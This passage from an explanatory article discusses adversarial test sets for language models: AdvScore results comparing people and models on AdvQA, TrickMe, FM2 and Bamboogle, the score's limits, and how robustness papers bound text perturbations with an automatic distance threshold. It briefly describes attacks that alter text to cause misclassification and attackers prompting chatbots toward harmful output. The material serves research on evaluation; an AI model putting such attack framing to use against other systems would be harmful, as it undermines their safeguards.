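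Sung and colleagues applied the score to four collections, using answers from people and ten models.

| Collection | AdvScore |
|---|---|
| AdvQA, which they created | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 |

The negative scores mean that skilled models did better than skilled people. TrickMe had the highest score when the researchers included only models available in 2020, but its score fell sharply as they added newer ones. The comparison ends in 2024, so AdvQA may since have become easier for models too.

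AdvScore is better suited to whole collections than to single questions. Each person or model has only one skill value, so if skilled models have a higher average skill than skilled people, the margin is negative for every question with a positive γ. If models generally do better than people on a collection, the formula can't pick out an unusual question that people answer better.

The score replaces the label condition with evidence that skilled people can find the accepted answer. It doesn't measure whether a reader would find the text suspicious or how close the text is to an original. A high score also doesn't show why the models failed, since they may lack a fact that the people knew.

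### How robustness tests handle the two conditions

Tests that alter existing texts often leave both conditions to a program. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), which compares defences for language models, describes attacks as changes that preserve meaning but cause a wrong classification. It limits the distance between the two texts by

G(x, x') ≤ ε

G is an automatic measure of distance, and the paper calls ε the "maximum imperceptibility threshold". *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* uses the same formula. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) considers imperceptibility necessary, but explains that researchers rely on automatic measures because having people check for it is inefficient and expensive.

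The formula guarantees neither condition, despite the name of the threshold. A comparison of defences can therefore count a model's unchanged answer as correct when it no longer is.

The forum post *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* suggests that much of the research on imperceptible changes gives little reason for studying them. For a test with no attacker, a simple reason would be that small changes usually leave the correct answer unchanged. Researchers using this reason would need to check the label condition, but they wouldn't have to claim that nobody can see the changes.

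In the 2025 reading-comprehension test *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, annotators check the label condition. When an attacker tries to make a chatbot produce harmful text, people have to judge the response instead, as they did for the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Whether the prompt looks natural matters little if the attacker is the only person who reads it.
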